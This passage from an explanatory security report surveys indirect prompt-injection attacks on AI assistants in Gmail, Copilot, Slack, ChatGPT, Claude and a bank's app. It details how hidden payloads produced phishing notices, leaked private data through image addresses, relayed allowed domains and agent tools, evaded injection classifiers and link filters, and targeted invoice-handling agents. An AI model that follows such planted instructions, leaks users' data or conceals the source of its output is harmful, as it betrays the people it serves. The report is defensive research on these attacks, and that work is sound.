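An attacker can also use a summary for phishing, which means tricking someone into giving up a password or money. A false warning from the attacker appears in the assistant's panel, where it can look like a notice from Google, Microsoft or the reader's bank.

#### Gemini in Gmail

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025), published on 10 July, describes a demonstration that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of flaws in AI products. The test email contained an instruction to Google's Gemini, in invisible text formatted to look as if it came from an administrator, to add a warning to its response. When the recipient clicked the button to summarise the email, Gemini followed the summary with a notice that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and a number to call.

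The email needed no link or attachment, which often make people and filters suspicious. 0DIN rated the risk moderate because criminals could send such emails in bulk but each victim would still have to request a summary and follow the false advice.

According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google said it had updated its models to recognise such payloads and block phishing links. Blocking links would not have stopped this demonstration, which used a telephone number. Johnivan (2025), in *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries*, lists further safeguards, including asking users for confirmation and notifying them when Gemini has dealt with a security problem. Some of these safeguards were reportedly not fully in place.

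The attack still worked on 15 July, when Kev Breen of the security company Immersive tried it, but this time Gemini's response began with a note that the email's signature included a hidden warning. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025), which reported Breen's test, also quoted a Google spokesperson, who had not yet seen criminals using the technique.

#### Microsoft Copilot

*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the security company Permiso in March 2026, describes similar tests on Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Permiso compared three ways of summarising an email with Copilot: the "Summarize" button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program.

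Copilot refused to summarise a short email with an obvious payload. When Permiso added normal business text around the payload, the results varied. The Outlook button sometimes gave a clean summary and sometimes included fragments of the payload. The chat pane was usually harder to manipulate, though it followed the hidden instructions in some mail programs. Teams was the easiest to manipulate and tended to give a normal summary followed by the attacker's addition, such as a security alert with a link.

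Permiso's tests show that a result for one Copilot feature may not hold for another, even though users are likely to think of them all as the same assistant. Permiso gives no success rates, so its tests can't show how large the differences were. In some tests Copilot also put recent internal messages into the attacker's link, so the phishing attack could also have leaked data.

Permiso reported the problem to Microsoft on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. Microsoft traced part of the cause to how certain mail programs displayed content and handled links. It began releasing fixes in February, finished on 11 March and published the flaw the next day as CVE-2026-26133 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Permiso does not report retesting the repaired versions.

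#### Bunq's banking assistant

The payload can come from a business record instead of an email. The security company Blue41 tested an AI assistant at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack that began with a transfer of EUR 0.02. The testers put the payload in the transfer's description field, where the sender can write text.

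Nothing happened until the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions. The assistant retrieved the transfer with the rest of the account history and passed the description to its model. The answer included a phishing message disguised as a request from the bank for the customer to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's app, and it could mention real transactions because the assistant could see the customer's account.

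Bunq already had guardrails, which are filters meant to catch malicious text. Blue41 found that they detected a crude payload with high confidence but missed one written to resemble ordinary transaction data. As with Gibney's forged thread, the text itself contained little that a filter could recognise. The description became harmful only when the assistant combined it with a customer's question and presented the answer as its own.

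Blue41 discussed several changes with Bunq, the bank, such as withholding transaction descriptions from the model unless a question requires them, restricting links in the model's answers and monitoring it for unusual behaviour. The two companies then checked that Bunq's changes had fixed the flaw. Blue41 describes a controlled demonstration and gives no attack success rate. It also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that filters alone are not enough.

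#### Filtering the output, and signs of real use

Phishing in a summary is easier to detect than a false invoice amount because it has to tell the reader to do something. Figueroa recommends scanning summaries for telephone numbers, web addresses and urgent language about security. Legitimate emails contain these too, so some warnings would be false alarms. Software could reduce these by checking whether the number or link appears in the displayed email. The scan would miss a false amount such as EUR 46,200 because it looks like any other invoice total.

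The Gemini, Copilot and Bunq cases were all tests by researchers. By October 2026 criminals were trying related methods. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. Forcepoint's *Invisible Prompts Turn AI Summaries into Attack Vectors* describes short-lived web pages with hidden text aimed at AI summarisers. A payload in an email or on a web page shows that someone attempted an attack, but not that a model followed the instructions or that a reader believed the result.

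### Do readers catch the errors?

Permiso argues that people trust a polished summary panel more than the email it summarizes, because years of warnings have taught them to be suspicious of email but not of their assistant. This is plausible, but Permiso did not measure it.

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, September 2026) provides some experimental evidence that false summaries influence people even when they have seen the original. Participants watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian, read an AI-generated summary that was either accurate or misleading, and then took a test of what they remembered from the video. Those who had read a misleading summary were significantly less likely to remember the event correctly.

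The researchers also examined how often AI makes such mistakes without an attacker. They asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of two short animated clips, each showing a collision. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries left out that the car hit the pedestrian. Summarising video differs from summarising email, so the rate doesn't apply to office work. But a missing fact in an email summary could also be an ordinary mistake, so a company would need more evidence before blaming a payload.

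Sim and colleagues question the common assumption that a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the AI's work, will correct its errors. Their experiment tested memory, but an office worker can usually reopen the email. It did not measure how often people reopen it, or whether they would notice a wrong amount when money was at stake. Many people who rely on a summary are less able to catch errors than the participants were, because they have never seen the original.

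The finding suggests that reviewers should compare a summary with the document itself, not with their memory of it. A clerk who read the supplier's email yesterday might otherwise accept a false summary and misremember the amount. Checking every line would take away most of the time saved, so a company might check only amounts, dates, bank details and any request to click, call or pay.

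## Summaries that leak private data

A completely accurate summary can still send private information to an attacker. The leak happens when the assistant's panel displays the summary, so a clerk who checks the amounts and dates against the email will find nothing wrong.

### The three conditions for a leak

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three features that together expose an AI system to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to text that outsiders control, and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three. Injected text can't expose data that the model never receives, and data that stays in the user's chat window is of no use to the attacker.

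An email assistant meets the first two conditions as soon as someone connects it to a mailbox, which contains confidential messages and accepts new ones from strangers. The furniture maker could avoid this only by keeping either its own correspondence or its suppliers' away from the assistant, which would defeat much of the assistant's purpose. The third condition, a way to send data out, is generally the easiest to remove, according to Willison. His June 2025 post lists 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way out for the data.

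The three conditions don't predict how often a payload will work, since the model may ignore it. Willison argues that attackers can keep trying, so a defence that stops 99% of attempts still fails by the standards of application security.

Microsoft (2025) describes four ways private data can leak. The model's answer can include an image that the browser loads automatically or a link for the user to click. An agent can call a tool that sends or publishes data, such as one that writes to a public code repository. A tool can also serve as a covert channel. If an outsider can observe whether the tool ran, the agent can reveal one bit of information, a yes or a no, by calling it or not.

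An assistant that can reply to suppliers can send private data straight to an attacker, because the attacker may be the supplier. Leaks through images and links are easier to overlook. Even if a summariser can't send messages, its display panel sends a request each time it loads an image from an outside server, and that request can contain private data.

### How displaying an answer sends data

Language models often format their answers in Markdown, which the chat panel converts into a web page. To include a picture, the model writes the picture's web address, and the browser requests the picture from the server at that address.

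A web address can carry data as well as a location. Search sites put the search terms in it, for example, and servers commonly log the full address of each request. Suppose a payload gets the model to add a supplier's account number to the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the clerk's browser tries to display the image, it sends the account number to that server. The clerk may see a broken picture, or nothing noticeable if the image is a single pixel.

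Marketing emails use images in much the same way to record who has opened them. The sender writes the image addresses in advance, so they contain only what the sender already knows, whereas a language model writes the address after it has processed the user's files and can include private data from them.

Links can leak data in the same way, but only if someone clicks them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a phishing email make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. Microsoft fixed it that July.

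Chat programs such as Slack and Discord show previews of links by fetching any web address that appears in a conversation, even if nobody clicks it. Willison (2024) points out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that a chatbot in such a program could therefore leak data just by posting a link. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who described the problem, noted that apps can turn off previews for the messages they post to Slack.

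### EchoLeak: from an unread email to an attacker's server

The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security researchers found in January 2025 and published on 11 June. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account. *EchoLeak* is an analysis of the public evidence by Reddy and Gujral (2025), who did not reproduce the attack.

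"Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still required the victim to ask Copilot a question, which its users do routinely.

#### Arrival and retrieval

The attack began with an email, which could come from any outside address. The email contained text but no malicious software, so ordinary email security had little to detect. Microsoft could fix little at this stage, because companies need to receive email from strangers.

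Copilot answers questions with retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats for material related to the question and adds what it finds to the context. An email about one subject would therefore reach the model only when the user asked about something similar. To get round this, Aim's researchers wrote a long email with separate passages on common office topics, such as leave and the induction of new staff, and repeated the payload in each. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, so the attacker did not need to know what the victim was working on. Ravia does not say how often Copilot retrieved it.

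The safeguard at this stage was Copilot's permission system, which limits Copilot to material the user may see. The system worked as Microsoft had designed it, since the employee was entitled to read both the stranger's email and the company's files. But it did not stop the email from influencing what Copilot did with the files. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation". Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, sees it as ordinary prompt injection and doubts it needs a new name.

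Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's repairs reportedly included options to exclude outside communications from Copilot's answers in certain contexts. These options restore some separation, but an answer about a late delivery might omit the supplier's email explaining it.

#### The injection classifier

Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch payloads before they reached the model. Aim's researchers evaded it by writing the email as though its instructions were for the employee who received it, with no mention of AI. The email resembled ordinary business text, as did the payload in Blue41's test of Bunq.

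Microsoft's statement in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) mentioned only additional layers of defence. The company did not announce a specific repair to the classifier.

#### The link and image filter

The payload instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address. Copilot guarded against this by removing links to outside sites from the model's answers, but its filter recognised only the more common of Markdown's two link formats, which puts the address directly after the link's text. It missed the other format, which puts the address on a separate line with a label.

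This let the researchers leak data if the user clicked the link. Markdown images have the same two forms as links, and the filter had the same gap for them, so the researchers could replace the link with an image that the browser would try to load without a click.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft has since begun stripping embedded images and links of the second kind from outside content. This removes examples from the email that the model could copy, but a model can write Markdown without an example, so software also has to check the model's answer.

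#### The list of allowed image sources

At first the browser refused to load the image because the attacker's server wasn't listed in Copilot's content security policy. A web page gives this policy to the browser to specify the domains from which the page may load images and other material.

Copilot's list had dozens of entries, many for Microsoft's own services, and the researchers looked for one that would pass a request on. A SharePoint service did, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams service that fetched content from any address given to it and didn't require an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server using the address that contained the stolen data.

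Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral explain what Microsoft changed in the Teams service.

The email also contained an instruction not to list that email in the answer's references, so a user who saw a broken image had no obvious reason to connect the image with a stranger's email.

#### Which safeguard would have been enough?

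Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against each step of the attack. They judge that a strict content security policy would have stopped the zero-click leak, but that labelling outside text for the model would not. They based the ratings on reasoning, not experiments, and the ratings are not entirely consistent. In the table, they give a failing mark to excluding outside sources by default, yet in the text they argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The argument in the text is more convincing, because a payload that never enters the context can't affect the answer.

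#### Severity and affected customers

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both scores, listed in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rate the attack as easy to carry out and the loss of confidentiality as serious. Microsoft's score is higher because it also includes effects on systems beyond the vulnerable component and the possibility that an attacker could alter some data.

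Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the problem "before our customers were impacted". The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence anyone had targeted them. Microsoft was in a good position to check for attacks, since the Teams version sent its requests through Microsoft's own service. Microsoft didn't say in its statement how it checked.

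Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which Gruss told Goldman was very slow for a flaw of this kind. The company attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss said the flaw's novelty caused part of the delay, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the flaw to them.

### Slack AI: a link in the answer

*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2024, describes an earlier test of a one-click version of the attack on the assistant built into the workplace chat program Slack. The target was an API key (a kind of password that one program uses to access another) that a user had stored in a private channel.

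The attacker, another member of the same workspace, had no access to that channel but created a public channel with no other members and posted a payload there. Slack AI searched all public channels, including those the user had never joined, so a question about the key brought the payload and the key into the same context. The answer contained a false error message and a link to log in again. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker.

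The answer cited the user's private channel as its source, not the attacker's channel. Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that searching public channels was intended behaviour. The search did work as intended, but Slack's reply didn't address what the assistant did with the results. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published.

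### ShadowLeak: a request from the provider's servers

In EchoLeak and the Slack test, the data left through the user's own browser or a service it had contacted. *ShadowLeak* (September 2025), by the security company Radware, describes a leak that did not involve the browser. Radware tested ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which spends up to half an hour searching for information and then writes a report. The test user had connected the agent to Gmail and asked it to research the day's emails about a new employee.

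One of those emails came from the attacker. The agent took the employee's name and address from another message and used its web-browsing tool to open a URL containing them. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, where a company's network monitoring could not detect it, and nothing appeared on the user's screen.

At first, the agent refused direct requests to send personal data and treated the attacker's web address as suspicious. Radware's researchers studied the agent's displayed reasoning and revised the email until the attack worked. The final version had the agent encode the data before opening the address, so the software that made the request handled only a string of meaningless characters. Radware reports that the attack succeeded in every repeated test but does not say how many tests it ran.

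Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the demonstration is not evidence of real victims.

### Superhuman: an allowed domain that stores data

The email program Superhuman had a content security policy that blocked unknown domains but allowed Google Docs. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published in January 2026, shows that this exception was a mistake because Google hosts its online forms on the same domain. Opening a web address that contains an answer can submit that answer to a form.

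In the test, an unopened email among the user's recent messages carried the payload. When the user asked for a summary of the last hour's mail, the payload made the assistant add an image to its answer. The image's address pointed to the attacker's form, with the contents of other emails filled in. When the browser requested the image, it submitted the form. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

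Here, Google stored the data and the attacker read it as the form's owner, so the attacker didn't need a server. EchoLeak required both a server and an allowed service that would pass the data on to it.

Blocking the form would not have been enough, because Superhuman's assistant could also open web pages to answer questions. It accepted any address, so PromptArmor could send data out that way without using an image. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on the first working day after the report and released its first fix the next day. PromptArmor reported further findings in January, and Superhuman released more fixes within a week.

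Superhuman's fix protected only its own users, and OpenAI's agent Codex later turned out to leak data the same way. In PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, from May 2026, a user asks Codex to sort some emails, and the agent outputs an image that submits the emails' contents to a Google form. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

### Disclosures in the second half of 2026

#### Claude's web-reading tool

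A flaw in Anthropic's Claude shows how little an attacker needs to get private data out. Anthropic had designed Claude's web-reading tool so that the model could not write its own addresses, which blocked the usual method of adding stolen data to an address. The tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it also followed links on pages it had already opened.

In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul used this exception. Paul's website had links for the letters of the alphabet, with further links on each page, and told the model to find the user's profile by spelling out the name. Paul had written every address in advance, but the order in which Claude opened them revealed the user's name, home city and employer. This is a practical form of the covert channel in Microsoft's list, in which the agent's choices carry the information.

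Anthropic said that it had already found the problem itself. It removed the tool's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched.

#### CoSnitch and ReLeak in Microsoft Copilot

Two disclosures concerned Copilot. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that the security company Varonis had found a chain of flaws, named CoSnitch, that leaked sensitive data. The attack relied on malicious links and on planting material in the assistant's long-term memory. Microsoft patched the flaws on its servers.

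The second, ReLeak, is a set of three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team that found EchoLeak, now working as Cato AI Labs, disclosed them on 3 December 2026. As with EchoLeak, the attacker sent an email, and Copilot retrieved it when the user asked for something else. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three ways data could leave: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs). Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from the sandbox, but the block failed.

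Microsoft released patches on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato says it knows of no real attacks, although *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the findings under a headline about a campaign to steal data. The researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

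### Content security policies and blocked images

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. A content security policy is deterministic because the browser will not load an image from a domain that is not on the policy's list, whatever instructions the attacker injects.

The guarantee covers only domains, though, and an attacker can exploit what a server at an allowed domain does. The server may relay a request, as Teams did, or store the data, as Google Forms did. An allowed domain may also change owners. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security registered an expired domain that Salesforce's policy still allowed, and received customers' details from Salesforce's AI agent. Salesforce corrected its list of allowed domains and added a separate check on the addresses its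 agent could produce.

Attackers can extract data even through a vendor's own domain. In January 2026, PromptArmor tested Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's. The injected instructions included the attacker's Anthropic API key, and the agent used it to upload the user's files to the attacker's account.

A stricter approach is to stop loading outside images automatically. PromptArmor (2026) recommended this for email drafts in Notion's AI assistant, together with a strong content security policy and a check that Notion's image server could not relay requests. Reddy and Gujral suggest loading images through a proxy that accepts only signed addresses. The company's software would sign the addresses of images meant for display, so an address the model made up would have no valid signature.

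Amazon went further with its business assistant, Amazon Q. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon stopped making links clickable to stop data leaking through them. This is less convenient for users, particularly when they want to open the source of a claim. For a tool that summarises supplier email, plain text is probably enough.

These measures apply only to what loads or displays on the user's screen. A content security policy would not have stopped ShadowLeak, because the request came from OpenAI's servers. It also would not have stopped the leak through Superhuman's web-reading tool. Preventing such leaks requires limits on the tools themselves.

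### Why closing one exit leaves others

| Case | Entry point | Data reached | Exit | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Message in a public channel | API key in a private channel | Link that the user clicks | Patch from Slack |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Anything in Copilot's context | Image address, relayed by an allowed Teams service | Server-side fix, reportedly with filtering of links and images in outside content |
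| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Email | Name and address in a Gmail inbox | Web request from OpenAI's servers | Fix by OpenAI |
| Superhuman, 2026 | Email | Contents of other emails | Image address that submits a Google form; web-reading tool | Vulnerable features disabled, then several patches |
| Codex, 2026 | Email | Contents of other emails | Image address that submits a Google form | Fix by OpenAI |
| Claude web tool, 2026 | Web page | User's name, city and employer | Sequence of links that the model follows | Tool no longer follows links from fetched pages |
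| ReLeak, 2026 | Email | Work emails, chats and files | Image address, saved-file link or code in a sandbox | Three patches from Microsoft |

Most of the fixes with published details dealt with the route by which data got out. The assistants still processed outsiders' text together with private data, so an attacker who could still steer the model needed only one new route. Finding one can take skill. Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operated before they found EchoLeak. But once someone publishes a route, others can look for it in different products, as the Google form shows.

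New ways to leak data also appear as vendors add features. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent, could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that those messages could contain external images, which leaked data when the user opened the message. The payload could make the agent include download links that worked without a login for files in OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service. A month later, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) described another Copilot flaw, which exposed emails and login codes through Microsoft's search engine.

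Microsoft says it looks for variants of a reported flaw as well as the flaw itself. In July 2025, it described blocking image leaks in this way after a report from Rehberger, but the following year an image address was again one of the three routes ReLeak used to send data out. A filter for known bad routes has to cover every way of writing an address and every service that might pass one on.

It is easier to start with a tool that has no way to send data out and add only those the task needs. The furniture maker's summariser could display plain text, load no images and have no web access. Problems would return if the company connected a second tool, even one that is safe on its own. Willison warns that vendors can't protect customers who combine tools from different sources, since one may supply the private data and another a way to send it out. The company has to recheck the three conditions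 whenever it adds a tool.

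## Invoices and unauthorised payments

A company's accounts department routinely sends money to outsiders, so an attacker who wants money instead of data doesn't need a hidden route out of the company. Criminals exploited this long before businesses used language models. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, emailing from an imitation address or a hacked account. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* cites the Australian Cyber Security Centre's explanation that small companies are frequent targets because their staff often approve payments and change bank details based on an email, without an independent check.

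An AI assistant that processes invoices receives the same fraudulent emails as the staff, and many of these frauds need no payload at all.

### A million fake invoices in three days

Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft detected more than a million emails asking accounts departments for payments of nearly $50,000. The senders posed as chief executives and other senior managers of the recipients' companies, and wanted the money by ACH, the American system for transfers between bank accounts. About 88% of the emails went to users in the United States.

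Each email opened with a short note in which the supposed executive approved the invoice below. The invoice was for an annual subscription to ServiceNow, a business-software company, and carried the name of the recipient's employer. Under it were two fabricated messages in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase. The criminals had registered a domain resembling ServiceNow's on 31 July, three days before the emails began, and they directed payments to accounts at several banks.

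A careful reader could have noticed that the forwarded messages lacked the usual headers and indentation. The story also contradicted itself, because the executive in the thread wanted the invoice to go straight to the accounts staff, yet it arrived from the executive.

Microsoft also found long explanatory comments in the HTML of the emails, which are common in code written by AI. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, repeats the company's caution that such signs can't establish how much of the campaign AI produced. The emails were written to persuade people, and Microsoft describes no instructions to an AI reader. But a forged thread confirming a false amount misled Gibney's summariser, so these emails could also mislead a model, even though their senders had never considered one.

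Microsoft reports no completed payments. A million requests for $50,000 add up to $50 billion, but that is only what the criminals asked for.

### How a company pays an invoice

The process starts with capture, in which a clerk or a program copies the supplier's name, invoice number, amount, due date and bank account into the accounting system. Gómez and Sánchez gave this job to a language model.

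The company then matches the invoice against its purchase order, which lists what it agreed to buy and at what price, and its receipt, which lists what arrived. If the furniture maker ordered 6,000 boxes at EUR 1.50 each and the warehouse counted 6,000 boxes, an invoice for EUR 9,000 passes. Matching catches invoices for goods that nobody ordered. It generally doesn't check the supplier's bank account, because orders and receipts don't normally include the account number.

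The account number should come from the vendor master file. A manager authorised to spend that amount approves the invoice, and someone in finance releases the payment to the bank. In a careful company, different people maintain the vendor master file, approve invoices and release payments, so no single employee can invent a supplier and pay it. An AI agent with tools for all three jobs removes that protection, because one payload could steer every step.

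Companies also pay some invoices without matching them. A software subscription or a consultant's fee has no delivery to count and often no purchase order, so the company relies on a manager to confirm the purchase. The August emails requested payment for a subscription and supplied a forged confirmation from a manager.

### Four places where planted text could change the result

| Where | What a payload could change | What could catch the change |
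|---|---|---|
| Capture | The amount or bank account that the model copies from the invoice | Comparison with the purchase order and the vendor master file |
| Vendor master file | The supplier's stored bank details, if the agent handles requests to update them | A call to a telephone number already on file |
| Routing and approval | The queue an invoice enters, the person who receives it, or the agent's verdict that it matches an order | An approver who opens the order and the receipt |
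| Payment call | The payee, amount or date in the model's tool call | Payment software that rejects anything different from the approved record |

A fraudulent change to the vendor master file does the most lasting damage. A false account number read from an invoice affects only that invoice, but one saved in the file redirects every later payment until the real supplier asks about the missing money. The request can also look legitimate, because suppliers do change banks. An agent that updates the file whenever an email gives new bank details for a supplier will accept a fraudulent change even if the email contains no hidden text.

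Routing an invoice moves no money, but it can make a fraudulent invoice more likely to be paid. Staff are likely to be less suspicious of an invoice that a colleague has forwarded, or that appears in a queue of checked invoices, than of one from a stranger. An agent might also report that an invoice matches its purchase order when it doesn't, and a busy manager may approve the invoice because of that report.

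The risk depends on how many fields the model fills in when it calls the payment tool. If the model supplies the account number, injected text can make it supply a different one. If it supplies only the reference of an approved invoice, and ordinary software looks up the rest, injected text can at most cause the software to pay the wrong approved invoice or pay one twice. The injected text does not have to be in an invoice. In the test of Bunq's assistant, it was in the description of an earlier transfer.

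### A EUR 9,000 invoice in two payment systems

Suppose the furniture maker has received its 6,000 boxes and owes the packaging supplier EUR 9,000. A criminal with access to the supplier's email account sends an altered copy of the invoice. Anyone who opens the PDF sees the right amount and the supplier's real bank account, which ends in 4410. The model also reads hidden text that lists a different account, ending in 7725, as the current one. The table shows what happens to this invoice in a system that pays whatever account the model extracts and in a system that pays only the account in the vendor master file.

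| Step | Pays from the document | Pays only to the stored account |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | EUR 9,000, account 7725 | EUR 9,000, account 7725 |
| Matching | Passes, since the order and receipt support EUR 9,000 | Passes for the same reason |
| Approval | Manager approves EUR 9,000 for the packaging supplier | Manager approves EUR 9,000 for the packaging supplier |
| Account used | 7725, from the invoice | 4410, from the vendor master file |
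| Result | The criminal receives EUR 9,000 | The supplier receives EUR 9,000 |
| Still owed | EUR 9,000 | Nothing |

The model makes the same mistake in both systems. If the company pays the account given in the document, it loses EUR 9,000 and still has to pay the supplier, so the boxes cost it EUR 18,000. If it pays the stored account, the false number does not affect the payment, and software can compare 7725 with 4410 and alert someone that the invoice may be fraudulent.

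The criminal could print the account number ending in 7725 on the invoice, without using prompt injection, and the system that takes payment details from the document would pay that account. Hiding the number helps the criminal only if someone looks at the PDF, because that person sees the correct account.

Paying to the stored account protects less against a false amount. If a payload raises the extracted total from EUR 9,000 to EUR 19,000 and nobody compares it with the order, the company overpays by EUR 10,000. The money goes to the real supplier, so an outside criminal gains nothing and the company can ask for it back. But a dishonest supplier would gain, and only matching the invoice to the order would stop the overpayment.

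The stored account also has to be correct. If the criminal first gets an agent to replace 4410 with 7725 in the vendor master file, both systems pay the criminal. If the supplier sent one such invoice a month and waited three months to complain, the company would lose EUR 27,000 before it heard from them. A rule to pay only stored accounts therefore works only if the model that reads incoming documents can't change those accounts.

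The criminal's inside knowledge in this example is realistic. Scholten's *Attack spotlight* describes an attempt to divert a $500,000 invoice payment by impersonating a supplier. The attacker had probably used information from an earlier attack on that supplier to build a realistic email thread. An invoice that refers to a real order at the right time can pass checks that would stop an invoice for an invented order.

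### The campaign of 22 October 2026

Sublime Security observed the $88,000 invoice fraud, which included a payload for AI agents, on 22 October 2026. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists its 26 October post about the fraud, "Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents".

The visible part resembled the August fraud, including the invented reply chain. According to Trent, the senders attached invoices that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company, and used the names of the target company's co-founders or chief executive. Most recipients were financial controllers, the managers who oversee a company's accounts. A 10% discount that was about to expire gave them a reason to pay before checking.

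The senders hid the payload by encoding it in Unicode tag characters and setting those characters in white, one-pixel type inside a box with no width or height. They also marked the text so that screen readers would skip it.

The payload instructed an agent to forward the email, with its PDF unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target's own company. The address used plus addressing, a feature of many mail systems that lets a sender add a plus sign and a label after the mailbox name and still reach the same mailbox. The label was a variation on the financial controller's username, which suggests that the criminals had researched each target. They were still partly guessing, because a forwarded message would normally bounce if the company had no mailbox with the name before the plus sign.

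The agent only had to send the invoice from the controller's mailbox to the accounts staff, without stealing data or starting a payment. A rule against sending mail to outsiders would not have blocked this email, because it would have stayed inside the company. The accounts staff would have received it from the controller's mailbox rather than from a stranger, and Trent points out that it could also have triggered an automated intake process. The fraud could also work without the agent if the controller believed the invoice.

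Obtaining the $88,000 would have required more than forwarding. A company that pays only accounts stored in its vendor master file would first have had to add the criminals' account there, as a new supplier or as a change to an existing supplier's record. The invoice would also have needed a purchase order or a manager's approval, and the executive's forged name was meant to serve as that approval.

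Sublime tested the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some flagged it as an injection and recommended reporting the message. Trent does not name the models or give rates, and he reports no case of an agent forwarding the email or a company paying.

The October campaign was unusual for its time because its payload was meant for an agent that could act on the email. Four months earlier, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime was seeing tried to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless. Sublime calls an attempt to make an agent act "direct" injection and uses "indirect" only for attempts to mislead a security tool, but both are indirect by the usual definition.

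### Testing agents that can pay

Researchers have measured attacks on agents that make payments since at least 2024, when Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, including a bank account. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a text file. The agent must open the file, find the amount and payee, and call a payment tool. In the attacked version, the file also contains a payload with a different goal, such as a transfer to the attacker. Software then checks the state of the simulated account, so the attack does not count as successful if the model merely repeats the payload.

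Injected instructions often succeeded against the leading models of 2024. More capable models were often easier to exploit, because weaker ones tended to fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Results from 2026 are more mixed and depend on the attack, the model and the tools around it.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) includes a small test similar to the EUR 9,000 example. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each operated a cryptocurrency wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained a payload. One payload was a forged invoice with a substituted payment address, and both models ignored it. But both proposed a deposit to a fake service that an attacker had planted in documentation. The wallet's list of approved recipients blocked that deposit, as a vendor master file would block a payment to an unknown account. Each model ran each task only once. The research setting was also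 apparent to both models, which may have made them more careful.

*APort Vault* (2026), a much larger experiment, shows why a high rate of payment requests may not mean that attacks are succeeding. Models under attack could request payments under several sets of rules. With spending limits and a list of approved payees, they made a request in 13 of 15,969 attempts (0.1%). When the rules also included verification codes, they did so in 79.4% of 34,972 attempts.

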